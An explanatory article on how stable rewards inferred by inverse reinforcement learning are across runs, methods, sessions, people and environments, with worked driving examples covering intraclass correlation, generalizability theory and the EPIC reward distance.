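# Stability of inferred rewards across demonstrators, sessions and datasets

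## What is an inferred reward, and why ask whether it repeats?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person, animal or machine appears to want from its recorded behaviour. The result is a reward function, a rule that scores each step the agent can take, with higher scores for what it wants more. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had in mind both teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Both uses have grown since. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. On a much smaller scale, psychologists infer rewards from how people drive in simulators.

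We cannot observe the reward that a human driver is following, so we cannot check an estimate against the right answer. Instead, researchers often repeat the inference for the same driver a week later, for another driver, or on another road, and see whether they get the same reward. How informative such agreement is depends on what they repeat. Machine learning researchers have seldom measured the same people twice. Most of the studies that do so come from psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, and from choice modelling, the branch of economics that estimates tastes from choices.

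### A driver behind another car

A driver on a single-lane road is following a car that holds a steady 30 metres per second. The state describes the situation at one moment, here the driver's speed and the gap to the car ahead. Every two seconds the driver picks one of three actions: speed up by 1 m/s, hold speed, or slow down by 1 m/s. The transitions are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action. For example, a driver who goes from 30 to 31 m/s closes the gap by 2 metres every two seconds until changing speed again.

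Suppose the reward for a step is a weighted sum of the speed and the gap at the end of the step. Drivers A and B both put a weight of 1 on each metre per second of speed, but A puts 0.3 on each metre of gap and B puts 0.7. A would then give up about 3.3 metres of gap for one extra metre per second, while B would give up only about 1.4. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) also uses a weighted sum of features as the reward, and treats the weights as the driver's style.

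The benefit of speeding up is immediate, but much of the drawback comes later, when the gap has shrunk. The return is the total reward over the whole drive, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step into the future. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action, usually written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

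### From reward to choice, and back

People do not take the best action every time. Most IRL methods allow for this by assuming that the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

P(action a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) / sum of exp(Q(s, b) / σ) over all available actions b

The number σ is the amount of noise in the driver's choice. As it shrinks towards zero, the driver almost always takes the best action, and as it grows, the three actions become nearly equally likely.

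Suppose both drivers look only one step ahead, starting at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 metres and σ = 1. For driver A, the reward for going faster is 0.4 higher than for holding speed (a gain of 1 for the speed, minus 0.6 for losing 2 metres of gap), and the reward for going slower is 0.4 lower. Driver A therefore goes faster with probability 47%, holds speed with 32% and goes slower with 21%. For driver B, the probabilities of going faster and slower are swapped. Halving the noise raises driver A's probability of going faster to 61%. Doubling both of A's weights would have the same effect, so we can infer the weights from choices only relative to the noise.

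There are two standard ways to derive this formula. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive it for an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices spread out (entropy). Economists instead assume that the driver always takes the best action, but has reasons the analyst cannot see, such as an upcoming exit. If these hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the probabilities are the same.

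When γ is zero, future rewards don't count, so the value of an action is its reward. The model then becomes the multinomial logit, the standard model for surveys in which people choose between options such as a cheap, slow train and an expensive, fast one. Rawat and Rust write that the economist Daniel McFadden developed the logit for single choices in 1973 and that Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. A choice survey is therefore a one-step case of the problem that IRL tries to solve, so evidence about whether the weights estimated from these surveys repeat is also relevant to IRL.

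IRL uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the weights from recorded actions. In the simplest version, the analyst starts with trial weights, computes the policy they imply, and works out the speeds and gaps that policy would produce. The analyst then raises the weight on speed if the recorded driver went faster than the simulated one, and raises the weight on the gap if the recorded driver kept more distance. This repeats until the discounted totals match. When the reward is a weighted sum like this one, the weights that match the totals are also the ones that make the recorded actions most probable. Newer methods replace the two weights with a neural network.

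### One record, many rewards

In a benchmark, the researcher writes the reward, trains an artificial agent on it and checks whether IRL recovers it. With people, the true reward is unknown. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward for many tasks as "inaccessible to introspection", and an inferred reward can rarely be compared with the true one outside benchmarks. Asking the driver yields one more measurement, with its own errors. Even in a game with a published score, players may have a different reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a highway game in which players collect points at a rate that grows with the square of their speed. Players may care about more than points, and someone who hates crashing will drive as though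 the penalty for a crash were larger than it is in the rules.

A longer record would not fix this. Ng and Russell called the difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. Cao and colleagues show how large the set is. If the driver's speeds and gaps are each sorted into ten bins, there are 100 states, with three actions each, so an unrestricted reward function consists of 300 numbers. The record can supply three action probabilities per state, but these add up to one, so only 200 of the probabilities are independent and 100 of the reward's numbers remain free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values assigned to the 100 states, exactly one reward matches those values and produces the observed policy. These rewards differ by potential shaping, a discounted bonus for the next state minus a bonus for the present one. The surplus persists even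 with infinite data, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found the same for several other kinds of data.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability. This reward fits perfectly, and it describes a driver who brakes at short gaps because doing so is pleasant in itself. Under this reward, every state has a value of zero, however the road behaves. The predicted driving is therefore the same on ice as on dry asphalt, whereas a driver who wanted to avoid a collision would brake earlier on ice.

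The surplus of possible rewards is harmless for some purposes. Someone who only needs an optimal policy can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The surplus becomes a problem when the reward has to carry over to new conditions, or when the reward itself is the finding, as in psychology.

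Analysts get a single answer by adding assumptions. Describing the reward with two weights instead of 300 free numbers greatly narrows the range of possible rewards. Assuming a fixed model of how people plan narrows it too, but that model may be wrong. A driver who brakes late may care little about the gap, or may simply not look far ahead. The same assumptions will apply the next time the analyst runs the method, and they will push the answer in the same direction.

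### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that adds 3 kilograms to every reading will show 73 for a 70-kilogram person today, tomorrow and next month. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that repeats when one repeats the measurement. If fifty people step on this scale twice, the differences between their readings stay almost the same, so its reliability is close to perfect. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. The reading of 73 is wrong as a measure of body weight, and repeated weighings on the same scale will not reveal the error. The term "true score" in test theory can be misleading here, because it means the part of a reading that repeats, which for this person is 73.

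Validity also depends on the use, so the textbook chapter *Validity* warns against calling a measure valid without saying for what. The faulty scale is fine for ranking people or tracking a diet, but not for working out a dose of medicine by body weight. Inferred rewards can likewise be valid for one use and not another. If a method returns all of driver A's reward weights at half their proper size, they still give the right rate at which A trades gap for speed, but the wrong prediction of how often A will speed up.

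A second instrument can expose the fault only if it does not share it. Another scale from the same bad batch would give the same wrong weight. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, based their account of measurement on this point. They define reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones, with every degree of independence in between. In one of their examples, a study of animal drives, hunger and thirst measured with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each did with its own retest (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48. Much of what the wheel measured consistently therefore seems to have been an effect of the wheel rather than of hunger or thirst.

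Low reliability is easier to interpret. If driver A's weight on the gap is estimated at 0.3 one week and 0.9 the next, the two estimates cannot both describe a lasting preference.

### Five kinds of repetition

Studies that report a stable reward may have repeated quite different things.

| What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Training run | Person, recorded behaviour, method |
| Method | Person, recorded behaviour |
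| Session | Person, task, method |
| Person | Task, method |
| Dataset or environment | Method, and sometimes the person |

Repeating a training run on the same data with different random starting numbers can show how much the result depends on those numbers. Kim and colleagues did this with data from the highway game's 47 players, and the rewards from different runs correlated at about 0.87. The runs agreed only at 0.17 to 0.28 on another quantity, the change in how far ahead players look when a car is near. One part of a fitted model can therefore repeat much better than another. Repeated runs cannot show how stable a person is, because each person has supplied only one record.

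Applying a new method to the same data shows how much the result depends on the estimator. Kim and colleagues compared their method, which assumes people look a limited distance ahead, with a standard one that assumes planning without such a limit. On the highway game, the two rewards correlated at 0.857, only slightly less than two runs of the same method. On a second task, crossing a road on foot, the correlation was about 0.75, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 between runs of either method. But both methods use the same records and build on the same exponential choice rule, so an error in what they share would leave the correlation high.

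The same person's behaviour varies between sessions with things like mood, practice, traffic, and chance events in a short record. If the inferred reward stays much the same despite this variation, it describes something that lasts. If it changes, the driver may have changed or the estimate may be too noisy, and two sessions are usually not enough to tell which. In either case, comparing sessions does not reveal a constant error, like the 3 kilograms on the scale.

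Testing an inferred reward on new people shows how far it holds beyond the individual. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted rewards to drivers on real roads and found that most of them cared about lowering the risk to the front and the rear, while the weights on speed, comfort and interaction with others varied. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) studied intersections without traffic lights and found that faster trajectories went with smaller individual weights, which it interprets as lower sensitivity to safety. That interpretation is plausible, but a driver who was late that morning could produce the same pattern. Differences between people's inferred rewards combine real differences in taste with estimation error, and separating the two requires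 a second session with each person. The same problem arises when people label data for machine learning. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) discusses retesting the same annotator to distinguish disagreement due to subjective judgement from disagreement due to random error. It also cites a count that found this practice in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of computational linguistics.

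Of the kinds of repetition, only a new dataset or environment can shrink the set of rewards that fit. Watching a person in a single task can never identify the reward, as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, because infinitely many rewards yield the same policy there. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough if their transitions differ sufficiently, and so are two different discount factors. In the example with 100 states, the driving on either road alone leaves 100 numbers free, but requiring one reward to fit the driving on both roads leaves only a constant added to every reward. The two records have to be fitted together. If they are fitted separately and the results agree, the agreement may come from the assumptions used to pick one reward out of the many that fit each record.

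The proof also assumes that the driver wants the same things on both roads and follows the exponential rule on both. Suppose driver A's inferred weight on the gap is 0.3 on the motorway and 0.8 in town. A may want something different in town, or A may plan further ahead on one road than on the other and the method has wrongly attributed the difference to a change in what A wants.

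## How is repeatability turned into a number?

Suppose fifty drivers each drive the same simulated road twice, a week apart, and an analyst uses each drive to infer how much weight the driver puts on the gap. The hundred estimates will vary for several reasons. Some drivers want more distance than others. Everyone may drive a little differently in the second week because they know the simulator. And each estimate comes from one short record, so a few chance events can change it. To measure repeatability, the analyst works out how much of the variation comes from each source.

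### Splitting an estimate into parts

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each estimate as a sum:

estimate = population average + person's deviation + session's shift + noise

The person's deviation is the same in both sessions, and the session's shift is the same for every person. The noise is new each time and includes anything that affects one person in one session, so if a driver really became more cautious in the second week, that change counts as noise. Separating such changes from estimation error requires several drives in each session, or at least three sessions and some assumptions about how people change.

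If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total. Two estimates for the same driver from different weeks share only the driver's deviation, so the covariance between them is the person variance. Dividing it by the total gives the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = person variance / (person variance + session variance + noise variance)

With variances of 4, 1 and 3, the ICC is 4/8 = 0.50, so half of the variance among the estimates comes from lasting differences between drivers.

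With two sessions, an analyst can estimate all three variances by hand. The covariance between the two weeks across drivers estimates the person variance. Half the variance of the drivers' week-to-week changes estimates the noise variance, because each change contains the noise of both weeks. To estimate the session variance, the analyst takes half the square of the average change and subtracts the noise variance divided by the number of drivers. This estimate is very rough even with thousands of drivers, because it uses only one pair of sessions.

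Researchers don't always give these values the same labels. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, call an ICC of 0.8 excellent, 0.6 good and 0.4 moderate. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, use "excellent" for anything above 0.75. Liljequist and colleagues think that whether a value is good enough should depend on the intended use, which seems right.

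### Same rank or same value

If we only want to know which drivers are the most cautious, we can leave the session variance out of the denominator, because raising everybody's weight by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. This gives the ICC for consistency, here 4/7 = 0.57. The ICC for absolute agreement, 0.50, includes the session variance. The Pearson correlation also ignores a common shift, as well as any change in how widely the estimates are spread.

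The three coefficients can differ a lot. Take five drivers whose gap weights in the first week are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

| Second week | Pearson | ICC, consistency | ICC, absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight is 0.2 higher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Every weight is doubled | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

Doubling can easily happen in IRL. If the drivers' preferences stay the same but they choose half as noisily, all their inferred weights double. Dividing each driver's gap weight by that driver's speed weight removes the doubling and returns all three coefficients to 1.

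In real data the differences are often smaller. Mkrtchian and colleagues had fifty people play a game twice, two weeks apart, in which they chose among four options whose chances of winning and losing drifted. The fitted sensitivity to rewards rose between sessions, with a Pearson correlation of 0.56 and an absolute agreement of 0.52. The lapse parameter, which captures random responding, rose much more and was barely repeatable, with a Pearson correlation of 0.05 and an absolute agreement of 0.01. An older coefficient, ICC(1), was −0.43 for the same parameter. ICC(1) assumes no common shift, and Liljequist and colleagues show that when there is one, the formula subtracts part of it from the person variance. They recommend computing all three ICCs. If the three are nearly equal, any common shift is small or absent, and if consistency is clearly higher than agreement, there probably is one.

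In economics, Jorgensen's *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* (2023) defines reliability as people keeping the same rank order from one occasion to the next in their willingness to pay, the money they would give up for something such as a cleaner lake. Rank order is enough to find out what kind of person values the lake most. But a government that compares the benefits of a cleaner lake with the cost of cleaning it needs the amounts themselves, so it has to count it as an error if everyone's amount shifts equally, even though the rank order stays the same.

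Jorgensen also objects to treating a precise average as a sign of reliability. If a thousand people answer, with a person variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 3, the standard error of their average is only about 0.06. But the ICC is 0.03, so the individual answers are almost entirely noise.

### The same error in a more uniform group

The ICC compares the error with the differences between people, so it depends on who takes part, even when the method is equally precise for every group. With a session variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3, a person variance of 4 gives an ICC of 0.50. If the drivers are more alike and the person variance falls to 1, the ICC drops to 0.20. If the study recruits both nervous beginners and racing drivers and the person variance rises to 16, the ICC is 0.80.

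Hedge and colleagues found this pattern in well-known psychological tasks, which they gave to students twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, participants report the direction of an arrow while the symbols around it point the same way or the opposite way. Opposite arrows slow people down, and the size of the slowdown is supposed to measure a person's control over distraction. In the first group of students, the slowdown had a typical error of just 15 milliseconds but an ICC of only 0.40. The reaction times with matching and opposite arrows had larger errors, 24 and 32 milliseconds, but higher ICCs, 0.74 and 0.66. Subtracting one reaction time from the other to get the slowdown removes most of the difference between generally fast and slow people. If we ignore shifts shared by all students between sessions, these figures imply that people differed by about 12 milliseconds in the slowdown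 and about 40 in the reaction time with matching arrows.

An experimental effect is easy to replicate if nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, but that similarity also makes it bad at telling people apart. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox. Variation between people is in the denominator of the *t*-test for such an effect but in the numerator of the ICC. The same will be true of inferred rewards. Nearly all drivers want to avoid a crash, so a weight on collisions should turn up in every sample and may still have a low ICC. That low ICC would show that the weight is a poor way to distinguish one driver from another, not that the method failed to find what drivers want.

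The standard error of measurement is therefore worth reporting alongside the ICC. It is the square root of the noise variance, comes to about 1.7 in the example, and does not depend on how much people differ. However, it needs a fixed unit, which is a problem for reward weights because they can double when choices become less noisy. Shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, complicates both figures because it reduces the spread between people as well as the noise.

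### A ceiling on correlations

Psychologists often want to know whether an inferred weight correlates with another measure, such as a driver's score on an anxiety questionnaire. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation, and Spearman's attenuation formula gives how much it weakens.

Write the estimated weight as T + e and the questionnaire score as U + f, where T and U are the parts that repeat, and e and f are noise unrelated to anything else. The covariance between the two measures is then just the covariance between T and U. To get a correlation, we divide by the standard deviations of the two measures, and noise makes these larger. The reliability of the weight is the variance of T divided by the variance of T + e, so the standard deviation of T is the square root of the reliability times that of the estimate. The same holds for the questionnaire, which gives:

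observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of weight × reliability of questionnaire)

The ICC for consistency is the right coefficient here, because a shift common to all drivers leaves correlations unchanged. With reliabilities of 0.57 for the weight and 0.80 for the questionnaire, the square root of their product is 0.68, so a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.27 and a perfect one as 0.68. If the questionnaire had no error, the ceiling would be 0.76. That ceiling also limits how closely the estimated weights can correlate with the drivers' true weights, so an inferred reward that repeats poorly cannot be very accurate about how drivers' preferences differ.

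The formula can also be used to correct an observed correlation for unreliability, by dividing it by the square root. Hedge and colleagues did this for two tests of holding back a response, and the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. They treat the corrected figures as illustrations because the correlation and the reliabilities are uncertain. The correction can also go wrong when the errors in the two measures are related. A slow lorry that holds a driver up during a short recording may distort the inferred weights on speed and gap together, making them seem connected even if the drivers' actual preferences are not.

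Low reliability makes it harder to detect differences between groups, such as patients and healthy people. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) show this in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, and quote several papers that state that reliability does not matter for such comparisons. When group membership is known without error, the observed difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.57, a true difference of 0.8 becomes 0.6. By the standard formula they use, the study then needs 86 people instead of 49 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They suspect that the mistake comes from confusing two kinds of "group effect". One is an effect that everyone shows, like the flanker slowdown, which is easier to detect when people are alike. The other is a difference between groups,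 which is a form of difference between people.

The fitting procedure can also limit repeatability. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) simulated choices from known parameter values and fitted the same model to them. The fit recovered most parameters well, but its estimates of one reward-sensitivity parameter correlated with the known values at only 0.46. A parameter that the method cannot recover from simulated data is unlikely to repeat well in people.

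### Several sources of error at once

The example so far has used one road, one method and one training run. Generalizability theory extends the calculation to studies that vary several conditions together. The driver being measured is called the object of measurement, and each kind of condition, such as road or session, is called a facet. The analyst must first decide which other observations would be acceptable substitutes for the one at hand (*Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory*). Differences between roads are a source of error if any ordinary road would do, but not if the claim concerns only one particular motorway.

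In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) applied the theory to artificial agents that learn to pick up a ball on small maps. For each of two network designs, he trained 30 agents from different random starting points and had every agent play each of 64 maps three times. For the design without memory, differences between maps made up about 37% of the variance in success, chance differences between replays of the same agent on the same map about 54%, and lasting differences between agents only about 1%.

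These shares determine what a researcher should collect more of. Reveron-Fonseca also looked at a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, and 76% of the variation in that verdict was replay noise. Using the verdict to detect a 10-point difference between the designs would take 93 agents per design, or 46 if each agent is tested three times. Using the success rate would take 11 agents, and extra tests would only lower this to 9.

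Suppose 40 drivers each drive three roads in each of two sessions, and an analyst applies two IRL methods to every record, running each method five times. The design is crossed because it includes every combination of conditions for every driver. It produces 2,400 estimates of each weight. The analyst can split the variance in these estimates into components, such as variance between drivers or between sessions, and use them to answer different questions.

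| Variance component | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Person | Do drivers differ in a way that holds across sessions, roads and methods? |
| Session | Does everyone's weight shift from one week to the next? |
| Person × session | Do individual drivers shift in their own ways? |
| Road | Does one road give everyone a higher weight? |
| Person × road | Does a driver's rank depend on the road? |
| Method | Does one method give higher weights for everyone? |
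| Person × method | Do the methods rank the drivers differently? |
| Person × session × road | How much is specific to a single drive, including chance events in its record? |
| Training run | How much do the random starting numbers matter? |

The full design has several more interactions, which usually have no simple interpretation. All five training runs use the same record, so a chance event in it affects all five. Measuring the noise from short records requires several drives per driver on the same road in the same session.

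The crossed design also separates sources of variance that a simpler study combines. In the example at the start, all drives took place on one road and the analyst used one method, so the person variance of 4 could include differences that hold only on that road or under that method. Suppose that 2 of the 4 holds across roads and methods, 1.5 is person × road and 0.5 is person × method. Suppose also that the noise variance of 3 consists of 1 for individual shifts between sessions, 1.5 for chance events in the record and 0.5 for the training run. The total variance without the common shift is 7, and the coefficient for consistency depends on what differs between the two estimates.

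| What differs between the two estimates | Variance they share | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 6.5 | 0.93 |
| Session | 4 | 0.57 |
| Session and road | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| Session, road and method | 2 | 0.29 |

All four numbers describe the same drivers, and a paper could report any of them as "the reliability" of the weight. *A novel metric of reliability in pressure pain threshold measurement* uses the same approach for pain measurements, with one coefficient for when only the session is new and a lower one for when both the session and the repetition are new.

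Once the components are known, the analyst can calculate how much a larger study would help. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the general formulas. For rank order, the error is the sum of all interactions that involve the person, each divided by the number of conditions averaged over. For absolute values, the error also includes the effects common to everyone. In the driving example, a single estimate has a coefficient of 0.29 for a claim about any session, road and method. Averaging ten training runs raises it only to 0.31, while averaging one run on each of three roads raises it to 0.43. Training runs are much easier to add than roads, so it is tempting to add them instead, even though they help less.

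The analysis must also account for how the conditions were combined. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) measured language models under 36 prompt formats, built by combining two sets of six. Treating these as 36 unrelated formats gave a coefficient of 0.629, while the correct crossed analysis gave 0.257. Similarly, driving six roads in each of six sessions produces 36 records but samples only six roads.

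### One coefficient per weight, or one per person

Everything above concerns a single weight, but a reward function has several, or thousands of values if a neural network represents it. One option is to compute an ICC for each weight across drivers. Another, called a profile correlation, is to correlate one driver's full list of weights from one session with the same driver's list from the other. The two methods can give opposite answers, as with these three drivers.

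| Driver | Collisions, week 1 → 2 | Speed, week 1 → 2 | Comfort, week 1 → 2 | Profile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 → 10.5 | 5.5 → 6 | 1 → 2.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 → 9 | 4 → 5 | 2 → 1 | 0.96 |
| C | 9 → 10.5 | 5.5 → 4 | 3 → 2.5 | 0.97 |
| **Correlation across drivers** | **0** | **0** | **0** | |

All three drivers care most about collisions and least about comfort in both weeks, so each driver's reward seems to repeat almost perfectly. But driver A's list of weights from the first week also correlates at 0.998 with driver B's list from the second, and knowing who had the highest weight in the first week does not help predict who will have it in the second. A person's profile correlation is therefore evidence of a stable individual reward only if it is clearly higher than the correlation between different people.

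Consistency can also be high when the profile correlation is low. Suppose the road is wet in the second week, and every driver's weight on speed falls by 3 while the weight on the gap rises by 3. The order of the drivers is unchanged, so each weight has a consistency of 1. But a driver whose weights on speed, gap and comfort go from 6, 3 and 2 to 3, 6 and 2 has a profile correlation of about zero.

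This matters for Kim and colleagues' results on the highway game. Their correlation of about 0.87 between training runs is a profile correlation, computed for each player over all five actions in 2,000 sampled situations. Their figure of about 0.2 for the change in planning depth near another car compares players with one another. The difference in the kind of coefficient may therefore explain some of the large gap between the two numbers. It cannot explain all of it, because on their street-crossing task the corresponding change in planning depth correlated at 0.75 between two runs.

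Linking rewards to anxiety, or adapting a car to its owner, requires repeatable differences between people's weights. A stable profile may be enough to teach a car to drive like a typical person. But profile correlations also depend on the units of the features and the situations included, and they can be low even when two rewards lead to the same optimal driving.

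## When do two reward functions count as the same?

Two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still describe the same preferences, so comparing them number by number can be badly misleading. Before measuring how far apart two inferred rewards are, we need to decide which differences to ignore.

### Changes that never affect the best behaviour

Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. In effect, the driver receives the discounted potential of the new state and pays the potential of the old one. Over three steps, the return changes by

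[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel because each one is added at one step and subtracted at the next. On a long drive, the discount shrinks the last potential to almost nothing, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The driver cannot influence the starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

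Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved a converse, which Gleave and colleagues restate, that any other addition to the reward will, for some reward and some transitions, leave none of the original optimal policies optimal. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also preserves the optimal policies, because it is equivalent to shaping with the same potential in every state.

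Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, since it multiplies every return by that number. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two rewards equivalent if rescaling and shaping can turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies under any transition dynamics and from any starting state.

If people follow the exponential choice rule, shaping does not change their choice probabilities, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Doubling the reward, however, makes their choices more consistent. A distance that ignores scale therefore compares what people want but not how consistently they pursue it.

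### Changes that don't matter on a particular road

If we know how actions lead to new states, we can ignore more differences between reward functions. Suppose a driver brakes on ice and the tyres grip half the time. One reward function gives 10 for gripping and 0 for sliding, and another gives 5 either way. The expected reward for braking is 5 under both, so every policy has the same expected return. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this redistribution over next states. It also includes any change to the rewards for transitions that cannot happen. The paper uses an earlier theorem that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by shaping, positive rescaling and redistribution.

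This has a surprising consequence for drivers A and B, who share a weight of 1 on speed but put 0.3 and 0.7 on the gap. Behind a car that holds 30 m/s, the speed at the end of a step is tied to the change in the gap:

speed = 30 + (old gap − new gap) / 2

With γ at 0.9, the right-hand side is almost potential shaping. A potential of minus half the gap gives a shaping term of (old gap − 0.9 × new gap) / 2. Subtracting this term from the speed leaves 30 − 0.05 × new gap, so on this road a reward of 1 for each metre per second of speed is equivalent to a penalty of 0.05 for each metre of gap. Apart from a constant, driver A's reward reduces to 0.25 times the gap and driver B's to 0.65 times.

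The two rewards differ only in scale, so A and B rank all ways of driving identically, and both would do best to drop back as far as possible. A was more likely to speed up in the earlier example only because it looked one step ahead and ignored how a shorter gap would reduce later reward.

In a study that compares gap weights, A and B would count as having different rewards, and on another road that difference could matter. If other cars cut into long gaps, speed and gap are no longer related in the same way, and A and B may prefer different distances. Whether two rewards count as the same therefore depends on where we intend to use them.

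### Why simple comparisons mislead

A smaller example shows what happens if we compare the raw numbers instead. Suppose the gap is either short or long, and the driver can choose either for the next step, which gives four possible transitions. The first reward below gives 1 whenever a step ends with a long gap. The second is the same reward after shaping, with a potential of −10 for a long gap and 0 for a short one. The third gives 1 whenever a step ends with a short gap, plus the same shaping.

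| Transition | Long-gap reward | Long-gap reward, shaped | Short-gap reward, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short → short | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Short → long | 1 | −8 | −9 |
| Long → short | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Long → long | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two long-gap rewards are equivalent, but their Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 13.5 and their correlation is −0.62. The two shaped rewards rank all policies in exactly opposite orders, yet their Euclidean distance is only 2 and their correlation is 0.99. Most of the variation in both comes from their shared shaping.

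### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to avoid this problem. It first puts each reward into a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · mean R(s′, A, S′) − mean R(s, A, S′) − γ · mean R(S, A, S′)

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions, with S and S′ drawn independently from the same distribution. The formula takes the reward for a transition, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, then subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state and the discounted average reward over all transitions.

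For the shaped long-gap reward, the average reward is −4 for leaving a short gap, 6 for leaving a long gap, and 1 overall. The transition from short to long becomes

−8 + 0.9 × 6 − (−4) − 0.9 × 1 = 0.5

The transition from long to long also becomes 0.5, and the two transitions that end with a short gap become −0.5. The unshaped long-gap reward gives the same four numbers, and the shaped short-gap reward gives them with the signs reversed.

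This works for any potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward, but it also subtracts Φ(s′) from the average reward for leaving s′, which the formula multiplies by γ, so the two changes cancel. The −Φ(s) from shaping likewise cancels against the average reward for leaving s. The remainder is γ times the average potential of S minus γ times the average potential of S′, which is zero because S and S′ have the same distribution.

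EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards across a set of transitions and converts it into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for the two long-gap rewards and 1 for the opposite pair. Uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, so a distance of 0.7 is very large. Even a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.10.

The result is a pseudometric. Like an ordinary distance, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. But it can be zero for two functions that are not identical, as we want here.

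Correlating two rewards' total returns over many recorded drives can make equivalent rewards look different, because shaping changes each total by an amount that depends on the starting state and, on short drives, also on the final state. When Gleave and colleagues tried this on a task in which an agent moves along a line, two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart, whereas EPIC estimated a distance of less than 0.001.

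### Which transitions to compare

EPIC computes the correlation over a weighted set of transitions called the coverage distribution. If both this distribution and the one used for the averages leave out a state, the reward in that state has no effect on the distance. Recorded driving contains few near-collisions, so two rewards that disagree strongly about them can look almost identical when compared on that data.

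The weights that the coverage distribution gives to states affect the EPIC distance even when every state is included. EPIC does not use the road's dynamics, so it treats drivers A and B as different. If speeds and gaps in the coverage distribution are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3 m/s and 10 metres, A and B are 0.19 apart. If the standard deviation of the gaps is only 2 metres, the distance falls to 0.12 with no change in either reward.

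Gleave and colleagues tested this sensitivity in a simulated maze where a moving point must get around a wall. They measured how far four learned rewards were from the true reward, using transitions from random movement, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two.

| Learned from | Random movement | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Comparisons between trajectories | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
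| IRL, reward depends on state | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| IRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |

No distance changed by as much as a factor of two, and the order of the four rewards stayed the same. This suggests that the distances can be used to rank methods that differ this much. But two sessions with the same driver may differ far less, in which case a 40% change due to coverage alone could easily be larger than the difference between the sessions.

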